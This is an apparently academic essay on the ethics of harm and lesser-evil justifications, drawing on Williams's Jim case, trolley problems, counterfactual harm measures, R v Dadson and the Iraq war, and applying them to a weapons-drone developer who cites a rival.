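If Adler caused Vera's death, he may be responsible for it even if he didn't make her worse off. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, argues that a person is blameworthy for an outcome if and only if their poor quality of will in relation to that outcome was one of its causes. Adler didn't care about Vera's life, and that is partly why she is dead. Baker cared just as little, but his indifference did not contribute to her death. Baker deserves blame for plotting to kill her, whereas Adler deserves blame for her death as well. This matches what most people think about the two men better than the theory of plural harm does.

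Gunnemyr also offers a reason against firing that comes from the outcome itself. An act can bring a bad outcome closer to happening, or make it more secure, even if the outcome will happen anyway. Baker's rifle might have jammed, and Adler removed that chance of Vera surviving by firing first. But this reason exists only if her survival was a relevant possibility, so somebody has to decide which possibilities are relevant. If Baker was so certain to succeed that her survival doesn't count as one, then on Gunnemyr's theory Adler has no reason of this kind not to fire.

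An act that causes a death is also not necessarily wrong. The passer-by who diverts the trolley causes the workman's death, and most people think she may do it. But because Adler caused a death, he has to justify it, and he can't avoid doing so by pointing to Baker.

### When no single act seems to matter

Someone who buys a factory-farmed chicken may also say that his purchase makes no difference, but for a different reason. He thinks one chicken is too few to affect what the shop orders, not that someone else would buy it if he didn't.

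*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) replies with a simplified model of a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in every 25 triggers the suffering and death of 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know their place in the sequence should therefore expect to cause 1/25 × 25 = 1 extra chicken's worth of suffering. Kagan thinks consequentialists can condemn the purchase because this suffering outweighs the pleasure of the meal.

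Other harms have no such trigger. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* adapts a case from Parfit in which a thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but by the last one he is in agony. Parfit would say that each torturer belongs to a group that together harms the victim. Nefsky asks why a torturer can't reply that he isn't part of that group, since his own notch made no difference. She notes that Parfit later admitted that his principles for deciding who belongs to the group leave out the acts he wanted to include.

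Adler can't give the torturer's answer, because his bullet was enough to kill Vera on its own. But Kagan's arithmetic does apply to him if Baker might have missed. Suppose there was one chance in ten that Baker would miss and Vera would escape. By shooting first, Adler takes an expected 0.1 × 40 = 4 years of life from her, instead of a minute. So if a replacement claim is 90 per cent likely to be true, a tenth of the original harm remains, which could still be a great deal for a product that kills many people.

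### How the baseline decides the verdict

All these disagreements affect what we should compare Adler's shot with.

| Baseline | What happens to Vera in it | What the shot costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Adler doesn't fire, and Baker acts as planned | She dies at 12:01 | One minute |
| Neither assassin fires | She lives | Forty years |
| Adler warns her, and she escapes | She lives | Forty years |
| Her own condition just before noon | She is alive and well | Her life, without reference to what would have followed |

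In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem argues that the right comparison depends on context. Suppose one man breaks your legs, and a second man would have killed you if he had found you uninjured. The first man seems to harm you when we compare what he did with everyone leaving you alone, but not when we compare it with what the second man would have done. This explains why people can be inclined towards either judgement. But anyone who hears about Vera knows what Baker would have done and still thinks that Adler harmed her, so concentrating on the first row of the table doesn't remove that judgement.

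Immerman's rival "worse than nothing" account compares what the agent does with doing nothing. This helps with a killer who would have used a knife if he hadn't used a gun, because he uses neither if he does nothing. It doesn't help with Adler, because Baker shoots Vera if Adler does nothing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, add that the account fails when an agent does several things at the same time. A more recent proposal, *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, still compares alternatives but gives priority to those that are relevant to the question a situation raises. The dispute over Adler would then be about whether his question was "Shall I shoot her?" or "Which of us shall shoot her?"

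### A formula with a default action

Richens and colleagues, who work on machine learning, make the choice of baseline explicit. They want algorithms that recommend medical treatments, for example, to take account of harm, and they give the first formal statistical definition of it. When the possible outcomes are separate and countable, it is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}.

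Here *a* is the action taken, *x* the circumstances, *y* the outcome, and *ā* the default action with which we compare *a*. The sum runs over every outcome *y\** that the default might have produced. The first term is the probability that the default would have produced *y\**, given what actually happened. The second is how much better off the person would have been, according to their utility function *U*, or zero if they would have been no better off.

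Richens and colleagues illustrate their measure of harm with a disease that kills half of the people who go without treatment. The first treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent, so 80 per cent survive again. With no treatment as the default and survival worth 1, the first treatment does no harm. The second has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered without it. The second also has a larger expected benefit, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 against 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, because it saves more patients who would have died untreated. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both. Richens and colleagues think that doctors prefer the first treatment because they give extra weight to harm, and their decision rule lets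 an algorithm do the same.

We have to choose the default before we can use the formula to get a number. If Alice keeps her own golf clubs rather than giving them to Bob, the natural default is that she keeps them, so she hasn't harmed him. If she works in a shop where Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. The choice of default depends on a moral judgement about what Alice owes Bob.

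Even a fixed default doesn't settle how much harm Adler did. If the default is that he doesn't fire, the total harm of his shot is one minute of Vera's life. But Richens and colleagues also define a path-specific harm, which leaves out any effect that an act has by changing what certain other people do. Adler's is calculated by removing his shot but keeping Baker's behaviour as it actually was. Baker didn't fire, so Vera lives in this scenario, and the direct harm is forty years of her life. They regard total and direct harm as two kinds of harm, and think it is ambiguous to ask simply whether someone did harm.

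Richens and colleagues use two further cases to show why both direct and total harm are needed. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob before Eve can steal two, and the theft deters Eve. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies without pain. The causal structure is identical, but most people think that Alice harmed Bob only when she robbed him. Richens and colleagues therefore use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. They defend using total harm by pointing out that Alice shot Bob because it would prevent Eve from torturing him. The appropriate measure then depends partly on Alice's reason for acting, and moral philosophers disagree about whether such reasons should matter.

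### Three treatments that form a cycle

In medicine, people often express harm as the proportion of patients who end up worse off under a treatment than they would have under the current standard of care. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that this measure can go wrong when there are more than two options. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis and rank six possible results from worst to best: death (1), infection that resists strong antibiotics (2), infection that resists weak ones (3), continuing latent infection (4), a cure with side effects (5) and a cure without them (6).

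| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die; 5/6 still have latent infection |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop infection that resists strong antibiotics; 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop infection that resists weak antibiotics; 1/6 recover without side effects |

Nobody can observe how the same patient would do on two treatments, so a trial gives only a range for the proportion who benefit. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off and the rest worse off. A doctor who wants at least as many patients to benefit as to be harmed can therefore switch to them. Weak antibiotics leave between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients better off than strong ones do, so the doctor can switch again. But between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients would have done better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. After two apparently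 harmless switches, the doctor is using a treatment that is worse than none by the same standard.

The cycle arises because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses, so escaping death counts no more than escaping nausea. Sawant and Stensrud built the example to show the effect clearly, but find that it persists under a wide range of assumptions about how individual patients would respond. The problem doesn't affect Richens and colleagues' formula in the same way, because that formula weights each harm by its size. With a single fixed default, the formula also gives each option one score, so the ranking can't form a cycle.

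Sawant and Stensrud instead propose calling a new treatment harmful if patients' expected utility is lower under it than under the current one. This always ranks treatments consistently once someone has assigned a utility to each result. If the utilities are just the ranks from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. If they are 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first with an average of 6, followed by weak ones with 5 and no treatment with about 4.2. Utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 reverse the order, so the choice of utilities now matters as much as the choice of baseline did before.

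Their proposal removes the cycle but doesn't solve Vera's case. Her expected welfare is only a minute lower if Adler fires, so the proposal still implies that he has done her almost no harm. It also rates the two treatments described by Richens and colleagues as equally good, although one of them kills patients who would have recovered. Comparing averages is a sensible way to choose a treatment for a population, but not to determine who has harmed whom.

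### What proof of a replacement changes

If the director of the drone company could prove that her rival's drone would have killed the same 100 bystanders at the same moments, then under the counterfactual account her company would not have harmed them. That would matter to anyone who thinks an act is objectionable only if it leaves people worse off. But if there was a one-in-ten chance that the rival would have failed, her company's drone still added ten expected deaths.

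Even with the proof, her company's drone killed the bystanders. The direct harm is 100 lives, and on Gunnemyr's view she is to blame for those deaths if her indifference to the bystanders helped to cause them. The bystanders also keep their right not to be killed, since they had not agreed to the rival's plans and could not be held responsible for them. And if two developers could each give the same proof about the other, the counterfactual account would imply that neither had harmed the people its drones killed.

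The director would therefore still need to justify the killings. The lesser-evil defence could help her only if her rival would otherwise have killed many more people than she did.

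## Killing one person to stop someone else killing twenty

Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he happens to walk into the square of a small town, where several armed men are guarding twenty captives tied against a wall. The captain explains that his men picked these inhabitants at random and are about to shoot them as a warning after protests against the government. Since Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one captive himself. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim considers seizing a gun, but this would clearly only get him and the captives killed. The captives and the other villagers understand the offer and beg him to accept.

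Bernard Williams set this case beside George's in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. He agreed with utilitarians that Jim should probably shoot, but denied that this was obvious. *Utilitarianism and Obviousness* (2004) defends utilitarians by arguing that they can readily explain why their theory's verdict on Jim isn't obvious, since it isn't obvious that utilitarianism is true.

A non-utilitarian needs another way to justify killing an innocent man. Jim can use both of the usual defences without contradicting himself, because they apply to different captives. Like Vera, the man he shoots would have died anyway, and the other nineteen survive because Jim shoots him.

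### A trolley and a firing squad

The passer-by who diverts the runaway trolley saves five people but kills a workman who would otherwise have lived. Jim saves nineteen people, and his victim loses much less than the workman does, because the captive would have died a few minutes later even if Jim had refused.

Jim's act is harder to justify in another way. If the workman jumped clear, the five would still be safe, so his death is a side effect of saving them. The captain will release the others only if Jim kills one of them, so Jim has to use that person's death as a means of saving the rest, which violates a more stringent right.

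The captives' pleading also matters. *trolley problem and aggression* discusses Guido Pincione's proposal that one condition for turning the trolley is that doing so was in each threatened person's interest beforehand, because it gave each of them the best chance of surviving. If six people are equally likely to be at any of the six places on the tracks, each has a 1/6 chance of surviving if the trolley runs on and a 5/6 chance if someone diverts it. If Jim chooses his victim at random, each captive's chance rises from zero to 19/20. The captives are agreeing at the moment of danger, whereas the workman, who might have agreed to the switch before he knew where he would be standing, now has every reason to object.

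None of this depends on whether the greater evil comes from a person or a machine. Kamm (2024) considers redirecting a flood, or an unmanned missile, from a large city towards a country town with few people in it. The townspeople hardly seem to have a stronger complaint about redirecting the missile just because somebody fired it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, a course handout, raises a similar doubt about Williams with the example of famine relief. The hungry need food just as badly whether government graft or drought caused the famine, so a wrongdoer's part in causing a harm doesn't by itself weaken the reason to prevent it.

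But it matters in other ways that Pedro is a person. He can still decide not to fire, so Jim is relying on a prediction about what Pedro will choose. *What Pedro could do* (Woodard 2007) contrasts two diagnoses of what act utilitarianism gets wrong in this case, one of which is that it misses the importance of what Jim himself does. The paper's title suggests that Pedro's options may deserve as much attention as Jim's. Pedro and the captain would also be to blame for a massacre in a way that no trolley could be. The handout suggests that even a consequentialist could distinguish Jim from Pedro, by saying that Jim acts as wrongly as Pedro but is less blameworthy because his motives are better.

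### Who may be harmed, and how much

Jim would have a different kind of justification if he could free the captives by shooting the captain. Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, calls a person liable to a harm if he has no right against it, usually because of something he has done. The captain would be liable to be killed in defence of the captives, so killing him wouldn't wrong him. The captives aren't liable to any harm, so Jim can justify killing one of them only as the lesser evil. In Rodin's example, a man rushing to save an infant from falling off a precipice knocks over a bystander and bruises his ribs. The rescuer goes against the bystander's right with good enough reason, which is usually called infringing the right, and he owes the bystander some apology or compensation.

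| | Harming a liable person, such as the captain | Harming an innocent person as the lesser evil |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies it | He bears some responsibility for a threat to someone's rights | It prevents a substantially greater evil |
| Harm to several such people | Consider each person separately | Add the harms together |
| Benefits that count | Only averting the threat for which he is responsible | A wider range, including other benefits to third parties |
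| His claim afterwards | None | Apology or compensation |

Rodin argues that both justifications are judgements of proportionality that depend on the same fourteen factors. Eight concern the person who threatens harm: how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, how responsible he is for it, whether he has a justification, whether he does the harm or merely allows it, whether he intends it, whether he has a special duty of care towards the victim, and how close his act is to the harm. The other six concern the person who steps in, and include the harm she does, her chance of success, her intention and her own responsibility for the threat. Harming someone is proportionate when the factors about the threat sufficiently outweigh those about the response.

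A defender's justification also depends on whether he is responsible for the threat. Someone who deliberately provokes an attack so that he can kill the attacker cannot plead self-defence. Jim has no such responsibility, since he came to the square by accident. A company that had trained its rival's engineers, or started the race that the rival joined, would have a weaker case than one that simply found the rival at work. Williams admits that examples like his leave out questions about how the agent got into the situation, and those questions may matter a good deal for a developer.

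The two justifications can also conflict. Suppose 500 soldiers are holding ten innocent people prisoner, and the only way to free the prisoners is to kill all the soldiers. Rodin thinks that each soldier is liable to be killed, but that killing them all would still be wrong. A liable person's death counts for less than an innocent person's, but 500 such deaths can add up to the greater evil.

Rodin also argues that a person who defends an unintended harm as the lesser evil may count only the good that comes from the aim of her act, not the good that comes from the harm. He imagines a surgeon who has promised his wife to be home by six and can only keep the promise by driving through town at 200 miles an hour. The surgeon knows that he may kill a pedestrian, but reasons that he could then use the pedestrian's organs to save a dying patient. He may not drive like that, even though one life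 would be saved for the one lost. If he were racing to fetch his wife, also a surgeon, for a lifesaving operation, the life she would save could count. By the same rule, the director of the drone company couldn't count it in her favour that a few early accidents with her drone would frighten governments into regulating the industry.

### How many lives are enough

It may be permissible to burn an acre of someone's land to stop a wildfire from engulfing five acres, but Rodin thinks it wouldn't be permissible to kill an innocent person intentionally to save five others. One explanation is that life matters more than land. Another is that the owner of the land can get compensation, so his right survives in a different form, but nobody can compensate the dead. Rodin finds it extremely hard to think of any case outside fiction in which it was justified to intentionally kill someone who wasn't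 liable and "would not otherwise die".

Jim's victim would otherwise die, so he falls outside this description. But that may not be enough to justify killing him. In 1884, an English court ruled that two shipwrecked sailors were not justified in killing and eating a cabin boy, though it was reasonable to think that all of them would otherwise have died.

On Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's illustrative figures, saving nineteen lives would oblige Jim to shoot if his act were like diverting the trolley, but would not even permit it if his act were like pushing someone in front of the trolley. Jim does kill as a means, as in the pushing case, yet even Williams thought he should probably shoot. The most likely explanation is that the captive has only minutes to live anyway.

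Suppose the captain had told Jim to shoot a shepherd passing through the square, and had offered to free all twenty captives in return. One person would die, as in the original offer, so the number of deaths is no reason to prefer either version. But the shepherd was in no danger until Jim arrived, so nothing weakens his right not to be killed as a means. To kill him, Jim would need a justification strong enough to overcome that right at full strength.

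*Deontology and the Arbitrary* concerns a threat of this kind, in which terrorists will kill their hostages unless you murder somebody else. Most people who reject absolute prohibitions think it would be wrong to commit the murder to save one hostage, but permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to save 400. There must then be a threshold somewhere in between, but if it is 27, why are 26 too few? A driver who breaks the speed limit to get a heart patient to hospital can weigh one danger to life against another, because speed limits exist to reduce such dangers. But on deontological theories that allow such a threshold, murder is wrong for reasons other than its consequences, so it is hard to see how any amount of good consequences could be weighed against it. Appealing to a wise person's judgement doesn't help unless she has some basis for judging.

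Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's account still has this difficulty, since one can ask why their optional range for the trolley begins at three lives. A vague boundary may be more believable than an exact one, but it still needs an explanation. The difficulty matters more to moral theorists than to most developers, whose estimates of how many people they will kill or save are probably far vaguer than the threshold.

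### Whether Jim may refuse

Helen Frowe argued in 2018 that the passer-by is required, not merely permitted, to divert the trolley. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer set out her argument in three premises.

1. A person must minimise harm to others if she can do so without violating anyone's rights and without bearing an unreasonable cost.
2. The passer-by can minimise harm by diverting the trolley, and this would not violate anyone's rights.
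3. She can do so without bearing an unreasonable cost.

According to Frowe's second premise, diverting the trolley infringes the workman's right not to be killed, but the infringement is justified. Judith Thomson thought that diverting it would violate his right. Alec Walen and David Wasserman reject the third premise because diverting the trolley makes the passer-by a killer, which they think is too much to demand of anyone.

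Gordon-Solmon and Pummer accept both of these premises but dispute Frowe's first premise. Frowe grants that the reasons for preventing harm and for respecting a right might be exactly equal, in which case the agent may do either, so her principle must be that a person has to minimise harm when the reasons for doing so are stronger. Exact ties would be rare, because if the workman's right exactly balanced five lives, the chance to save another person's leg as well would make diverting the trolley a duty. But if the reasons balance only roughly, as Gordon-Solmon and Pummer believe, even a sixth life might leave the choice open. They claim only that this is at least as plausible as Frowe's view, since she gives no argument that the balance must be exact.

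Gordon-Solmon's *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (2023) adds two more explanations of why a person might be free to refuse. She might have a prerogative, a permission to give her own life and concerns more weight than an impartial observer would. Or refusing might be a permissible moral mistake, meaning that she has more moral reason to act than to refuse, but doesn't do wrong by refusing. All three explanations could be true together.

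If Frowe is right, Jim must shoot unless doing so would violate the captive's right or demand too much of Jim. He has a stronger claim to both exceptions than the passer-by, because he has to kill a man deliberately and at close range. But concern for his victim gives him less reason to refuse, since the man will die whatever Jim does. If Jim may refuse when the reasons on each side roughly balance, a few minutes of one man's life probably do not balance the whole lives of nineteen others. A prerogative gives Jim the clearest permission to refuse, because it applies even when the balance of reasons is against him.

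The same dispute applies to engineers who are thinking of resigning from the drone company. Suppose the company has a lesser-evil justification and can't finish the drone without them. On Frowe's view, they might have to stay, unless the work required too great a sacrifice from them. On the more usual view, they could leave, and the company could abandon the project, even though continuing would be permissible.

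### What other people would do

In most trolley cases only one person can reach the switch, but *Necessity and Other-Defence* considers cases in which several people could prevent the same harm. Suppose one defender can stop an attack only by inflicting five units of harm, while another can and will stop it by inflicting three. If the necessity condition limits each defender only by her own options, the first may inflict five. The paper argues that nobody may inflict more than three, because the condition is meant to spare people harm, whoever would inflict it.

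In one of its examples, a man stands on a trapdoor above a crocodile swamp while a villain reaches for the lever. He can save himself by pushing the villain away, but the villain will then knock over an innocent bystander, and a crocodile will bite off two of her toes. Losing two toes is much less bad than dying, so pushing the villain is proportionate. But if a rescuer is ready to push the villain without hurting anyone, the man must leave it to her. He may have to do so even if her push would make a different bystander lose one toe. By the same reasoning, the director's drone would be unnecessary if a third firm were going to keep her rival out of the market with a drone that would kill 20 people instead of 100. It wouldn't matter that the director couldn't make a safer drone herself.

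The rescuer makes the defender's act unnecessary because she is willing to step in as well as able to. The captain could save all twenty captives by sending his men home, but nobody would say that this makes Jim's shot unnecessary. Every attacker could stop attacking, so if being able to prevent the harm were enough, no defence would ever be necessary. Judging whether an act is necessary therefore requires predicting what other people will do. Someone who can't know that a rescuer is coming may act on the evidence he has, even if his act turns out to have been unnecessary.

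He may also have a duty to reduce the uncertainty by trying to influence the others. Suppose one country could stop an aggressive state with a military intervention that would kill many civilians, and a second could stop it with diplomatic pressure. If the first country could persuade the second to act, the intervention may be unnecessary. Jim should presumably plead with the captain before he shoots anyone, if this won't make things worse. A director who believes that a regulator could stop her rival can't just observe that it hasn't done so, and may have to give the regulator her evidence and ask it to act.

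How long a person must wait for others to act depends on what he stands to lose. If a trolley is about to kill a man, he may divert it so that it breaks a bystander's leg, even though a slow-moving rescuer will probably stop it in time. If the trolley would only break his own legs, and diverting it would break the bystander's foot, he may have to risk waiting for the rescuer, because his injuries would heal. A company that would lose only sales by waiting for a regulator's decision has a much weaker case for going ahead than one that expects people to die because of the delay.

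### Refusing to take part

Thomas Hill observes in *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil* that some terrible crimes can apparently be prevented only by means that nobody would consider in a morally perfect world. If Jim refused to use such means, he would be acting as people should when everyone else behaves well, and he could say that the deaths were the captain's doing. But the captives' lives depend on what the captain will actually do, and they are begging Jim to take that into account.

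People might accuse Jim of self-indulgent squeamishness if he refused. Williams thought this accusation powerful but limited. Those who make it treat Jim's reluctance as an unpleasant feeling, which would matter very little beside nineteen lives. But Jim may be reluctant because he believes that shooting would be wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is mistaken. Williams also notes that George's wife has some reason to care about George's integrity, whereas the captives rightly have no interest in Jim's.

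Another argument for refusing is that other people's wrongdoing should count for less when we assess our own acts. *Necessity and Other-Defence* takes a case from Frowe in which a villain is about to chop off a man's arms. He can stop her by stabbing her, but her friends will then chop off the arms of five other people. The paper holds that he may still defend himself because the friends' crimes should be heavily discounted, though it doesn't defend this view in full. If Jim can discount Pedro's shots in the same way, refusing looks less bad. But we usually defend people to prevent wrongs, so it would be strange if wrongful harms always counted for little.

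The principle wouldn't help the director much in any case. If she discounts the deaths that careless buyers will cause with her drone, she also has to discount those they would cause with her rival's.

### A developer in Jim's place

In *What does matter*, Fried (2012) argues that we can't use principles drawn from trolley cases to decide when someone may do something socially useful that might harm unidentified people. She thinks such conduct accounts for virtually all the harm people do to each other outside crime. Her criticism applies to developers, who usually don't know whether their products will harm anyone, or whom.

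Jim knows that the captain will carry out his threat and keep his promise. A developer has to estimate the equivalent probabilities, which are the chance that the rival would do the greater harm and the chance that going ahead would prevent it. To see how much this matters, let *p* be the chance that Pedro will shoot all twenty captives if Jim refuses, and *q* the chance that the captain will release the other nineteen if Jim accepts. Suppose that nobody dies if the threat was a bluff, and that all nineteen die if the captain breaks his promise. Then

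expected lives saved by shooting = 20*p* − [1 + 19(1 − *q*)].

| *p* | *q* | Expected deaths if Jim refuses | Expected deaths if Jim shoots | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 12 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | −0.5 |

Uncertainty about the threat also makes the killing harder to justify to the victim. If *p* is 0.6, he would have a 40 per cent chance of surviving if Jim refused, and Jim removes that chance by killing him. If the threat is also distant, there is more time for the rival to change its mind or for someone else to stop it, so it is harder to show that going ahead is necessary.

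Rodin's discussion of road building comes closer to a developer's situation. He thinks a planner may build a new road even if she foresees that some people will die on it who would otherwise have lived. She doesn't intend the deaths, and her act is only remotely connected to them. Drivers choose to use the road knowing the risks, benefit from it, and in a democracy can help decide how safe it should be. Rodin contrasts this with killing civilians as a side effect of war, where usually the only mitigating factor is that nobody intends their deaths. He concludes that the accepted standards for such killing are much too lenient.

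The drone company doesn't intend to kill bystanders, and other people will decide how to use its drones. But those people are armies, unlike drivers on the road, who choose risks for themselves. The company hasn't asked the bystanders for their consent, and they benefit from its drone only if it keeps a worse one away from them. Even if the drone is the lesser evil, they may not have to accept it. Rodin thinks civilians may have a right to defend themselves against a bomber pilot whose mission is justified, though they may sometimes have stronger reasons not to exercise that right.

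The director could reply that the bystanders would have agreed if she had asked. Suppose her drone and the rival's would be used in the same war and would endanger the same million people, each of whom is equally likely to be killed. If the rival's would kill 1,000 of them and hers 100, then by building hers she reduces each person's risk of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. All of them would have a reason to want her to build it, much as each captive has a reason to want Jim to accept. But if her buyer is fighting a different war, the people near her drones are in the shepherd's position.

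## The Iraq war and whether the good outcome must be the reason for acting

Jim shoots one captive to save the other nineteen. Suppose he had misunderstood the captain's offer and shot the man for his watch. The nineteen would still go free, so the result would be just as good, but few people would say Jim was justified.

English judges faced a real case of this kind in 1850. In *R v Dadson*, a constable named Dadson told Walters, who had stolen some firewood, to stop, and shot him in the leg when he ran. According to Top Cover, a police magazine, the law allowed a constable to shoot an escaping felon, but stealing wood was a felony only if the thief had at least two previous convictions. Walters did, but Dadson didn't know that, and the judges upheld Dadson's own conviction for the shooting. English law still has a similar rule for self-defence, under which the jury must ignore a knife the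 victim was carrying if the defendant didn't know about it.

### When the agent doesn't know

The objective view of justification, which Edwards (2025) calls the simple view in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, requires only that a good enough reason for the act exist. It would have cleared Dadson if stopping a felon was a good enough reason to shoot, because Walters was a felon.

The legal theorist Paul Robinson defends a position of this kind, which he calls the deeds theory. The theory still allows people to be punished for what they were trying to do. Walen, in *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, agrees with Robinson and thinks a person who kills without knowing the facts that justify the killing is guilty of the equivalent of attempted murder, because the killer tried to cause an unjustified death but caused a justifiable one. Walen acknowledges that most writers on criminal law seem to regard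 such a killing as murder.

Dadson's conviction fits better with John Gardner's view that the agent must also act for the reason that justifies the act. Gardner adds in *Justifications and Reasons* that this condition is stricter in criminal law than in everyday decisions. The law treats the fact that an act is a crime as decisive, so it sets aside all the reasons for committing it. A defence such as self-defence lets a few of these reasons count again, and the defendant must have acted on one of them. Dadson couldn't have acted on convictions he didn't know about.

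Edwards gives an example that counts heavily against the simple view. A woman kills a man to avoid losing an inheritance. Unknown to her, he was about to set off explosives, so his death saves many lives. If the reason courts acquit people who have a justification is that they aren't at fault, courts can't consistently acquit her.

The legal philosopher Andrew Simester thinks that Gardner's original view is too lenient as well. Suppose an attacker runs at a woman, meaning to push her aside and stab someone standing behind her. She doesn't know that anyone is there, and kills the attacker to avoid a minor injury to herself. Edwards gives the reason against killing the attacker a weight of 99, saving the person behind her a weight of 100, and avoiding her own injury a weight of 1, so the reasons in favour outweigh the reason against by 101 to 99. Gardner's original view requires only that she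 act on one of the reasons in favour, so it implies that she was justified in killing someone to avoid a minor injury. Simester requires the reason she acts on to be at least as weighty by itself as the reasons against, so on his view she was not justified.

Even Simester's account leaves something to luck. Suppose someone acts for a self-interested reason with a weight of 11, and believes there are two reasons against the act, with weights of 100 and 10. The larger one turns out not to exist, although all the evidence suggested it did. Since 11 is more than 10, she has a justification on this account, even though she was willing to act against a reason she believed was about nine times as weighty as her own.

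Edwards therefore explores a condition that Gardner added in his later work. An agent is justified only if there was a good enough reason for the act and the agent would still have had an excuse if that reason had been absent. Dadson fails this test because he would have had no excuse for shooting Walters if Walters's record had been clean. Surgeons who separate conjoined twins can pass it. In a well-known English case, both twins would have died without an operation, and one was certain to die within minutes of it. Edwards imagines that the second twin had an undetectable allergy to an antibiotic, so the operation killed both. The surgeons would still have had an excuse, because they reasonably expected to save the second twin.

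If criminal courts adopted this test, Dadson's guilt would depend entirely on his reasoning, not on whether Walters was a felon. Edwards argues that a bystander who knew Walters's record still couldn't have used force to stop Dadson, even though people may use reasonable force to prevent crimes, because the reasons for the shooting would also be reasons against preventing it. A court could therefore convict someone for an act that other people had no right to stop.

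### The case for invading Iraq

A developer who cites a rival normally knows about the rival, so she isn't in Dadson's position. She is more like the British and Australian governments in 2003, which knew how Saddam Hussein treated Iraqis but gave other reasons for invading.

*Iraq and the Use of Force* (Cryer and Simester, 2006) divides the public case for the war into three periods. In November 2002, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in breach of its duty to disarm, gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of serious consequences. Britain then sought a second resolution that would expressly authorise force. When it became clear the Council wouldn't pass one, the government argued that it already had authority from an earlier resolution, which had authorised force after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It claimed that the ceasefire terms had suspended this authority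 on condition that Iraq disarm, and that Iraq's breach had revived it. Australia's legal advice was essentially the same. After the invasion began, British ministers increasingly emphasised the end of Saddam's rule, and the search for weapons of mass destruction found none.

Cryer and Simester find the argument from earlier resolutions unconvincing. Several Security Council members had made clear that they voted for Resolution 1441 only because it would not lead to force without a further resolution. If the argument fails, it matters whether the humanitarian benefits can justify the war instead.

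Britain could have used the benefits to Iraqis as a legal argument from the start. In 1999, it had defended NATO's bombing over Kosovo as the only way to avert a humanitarian catastrophe, and Cryer and Simester think a similar claim about Iraq would have been no more far-fetched than the one Britain made for the war. But the government presented these benefits only as a moral argument. In February 2003, Tony Blair said of the moral case for removing Saddam, "It is not the reason we act," but added that it was the reason Britain could act "with a clear conscience".

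### Whether a side effect can justify the means

Cryer and Simester begin with self-defence. When a man shoots an attacker to save his own life, the shooting is a means to his survival. They argue that any justification for an intended wrong must have this structure. The good outcome must be important enough, and it must be the agent's reason for doing the wrong. The response must also be of an appropriate kind. Taking the attacker's family hostage might stop the attack just as well, but it would wrong innocent people.

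They are more lenient about harms that an agent foresees but doesn't intend. In an example adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, two bombers are defending their country against an aggressor. Strategic Bomber destroys a munitions plant, knowing that this will kill civilians nearby. Terror Bomber kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Suppose the enemy government is also committing atrocities against its own people, and its defeat would end the atrocities, but neither bomber is fighting for that reason.

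Strategic Bomber may count the end of the atrocities in his favour. Nobody can avoid all harmful side effects, so Cryer and Simester ask whether it was reasonable to risk them, and every expected result of the bombing is relevant to that question. Terror Bomber may not count the end of the atrocities in his favour, because he killed the civilians deliberately and for another reason.

The invasion of Iraq involved both kinds of harm. The governments used force intentionally, so only the aim of enforcing the resolutions could justify the invasion itself. They foresaw civilian deaths without intending them, so they could weigh the humanitarian benefits against those deaths. Ministers could therefore properly mention the benefits before the war, when they were discussing the deaths it would cause, but they couldn't later use them to justify having invaded.

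Cryer and Simester base this distinction on the idea that law and morality forbid particular wrongs, such as killing people or using force against another state, rather than unreasonable behaviour in general. A justification is a limited permission to commit one of these wrongs for a certain end, and they see no reason to extend it to people who aren't pursuing that end. They also call it hypocritical for a state to use a convenient defence that didn't motivate it. They think motive matters to praise as well. Someone who helps a man into high office by keeping quiet about his extremist past deserves no credit if he was planning to blackmail the man.

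This explains why Blair's government should have been embarrassed to change its argument. It is harder to see why the change should matter to Iraqis, who would be just as free of Saddam and have lost just as many relatives whatever the government's motive.

The requirement doesn't demand pure motives. If a state defends Kuwait both to protect Kuwait's sovereignty and to keep oil flowing, Cryer and Simester would ignore the oil and ask whether protecting Kuwait was enough on its own. They also reject the objection that nobody can know why a state acts, since courts often have to establish the purposes of governments and companies. In American constitutional law, a law that restricts a fundamental right must actually have been made for an essential purpose that it serves, while most other laws need only serve some legitimate purpose that the government could have had.

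### Permissible acts and blameworthy agents

Enoch (2006), in *Ends, Means, Side-Effects, and Beyond*, replies that *justified* here can mean either that the use of force was permissible or that the government wasn't to blame for using it. He assumes the war did more good than harm, though he says he doesn't know whether it did.
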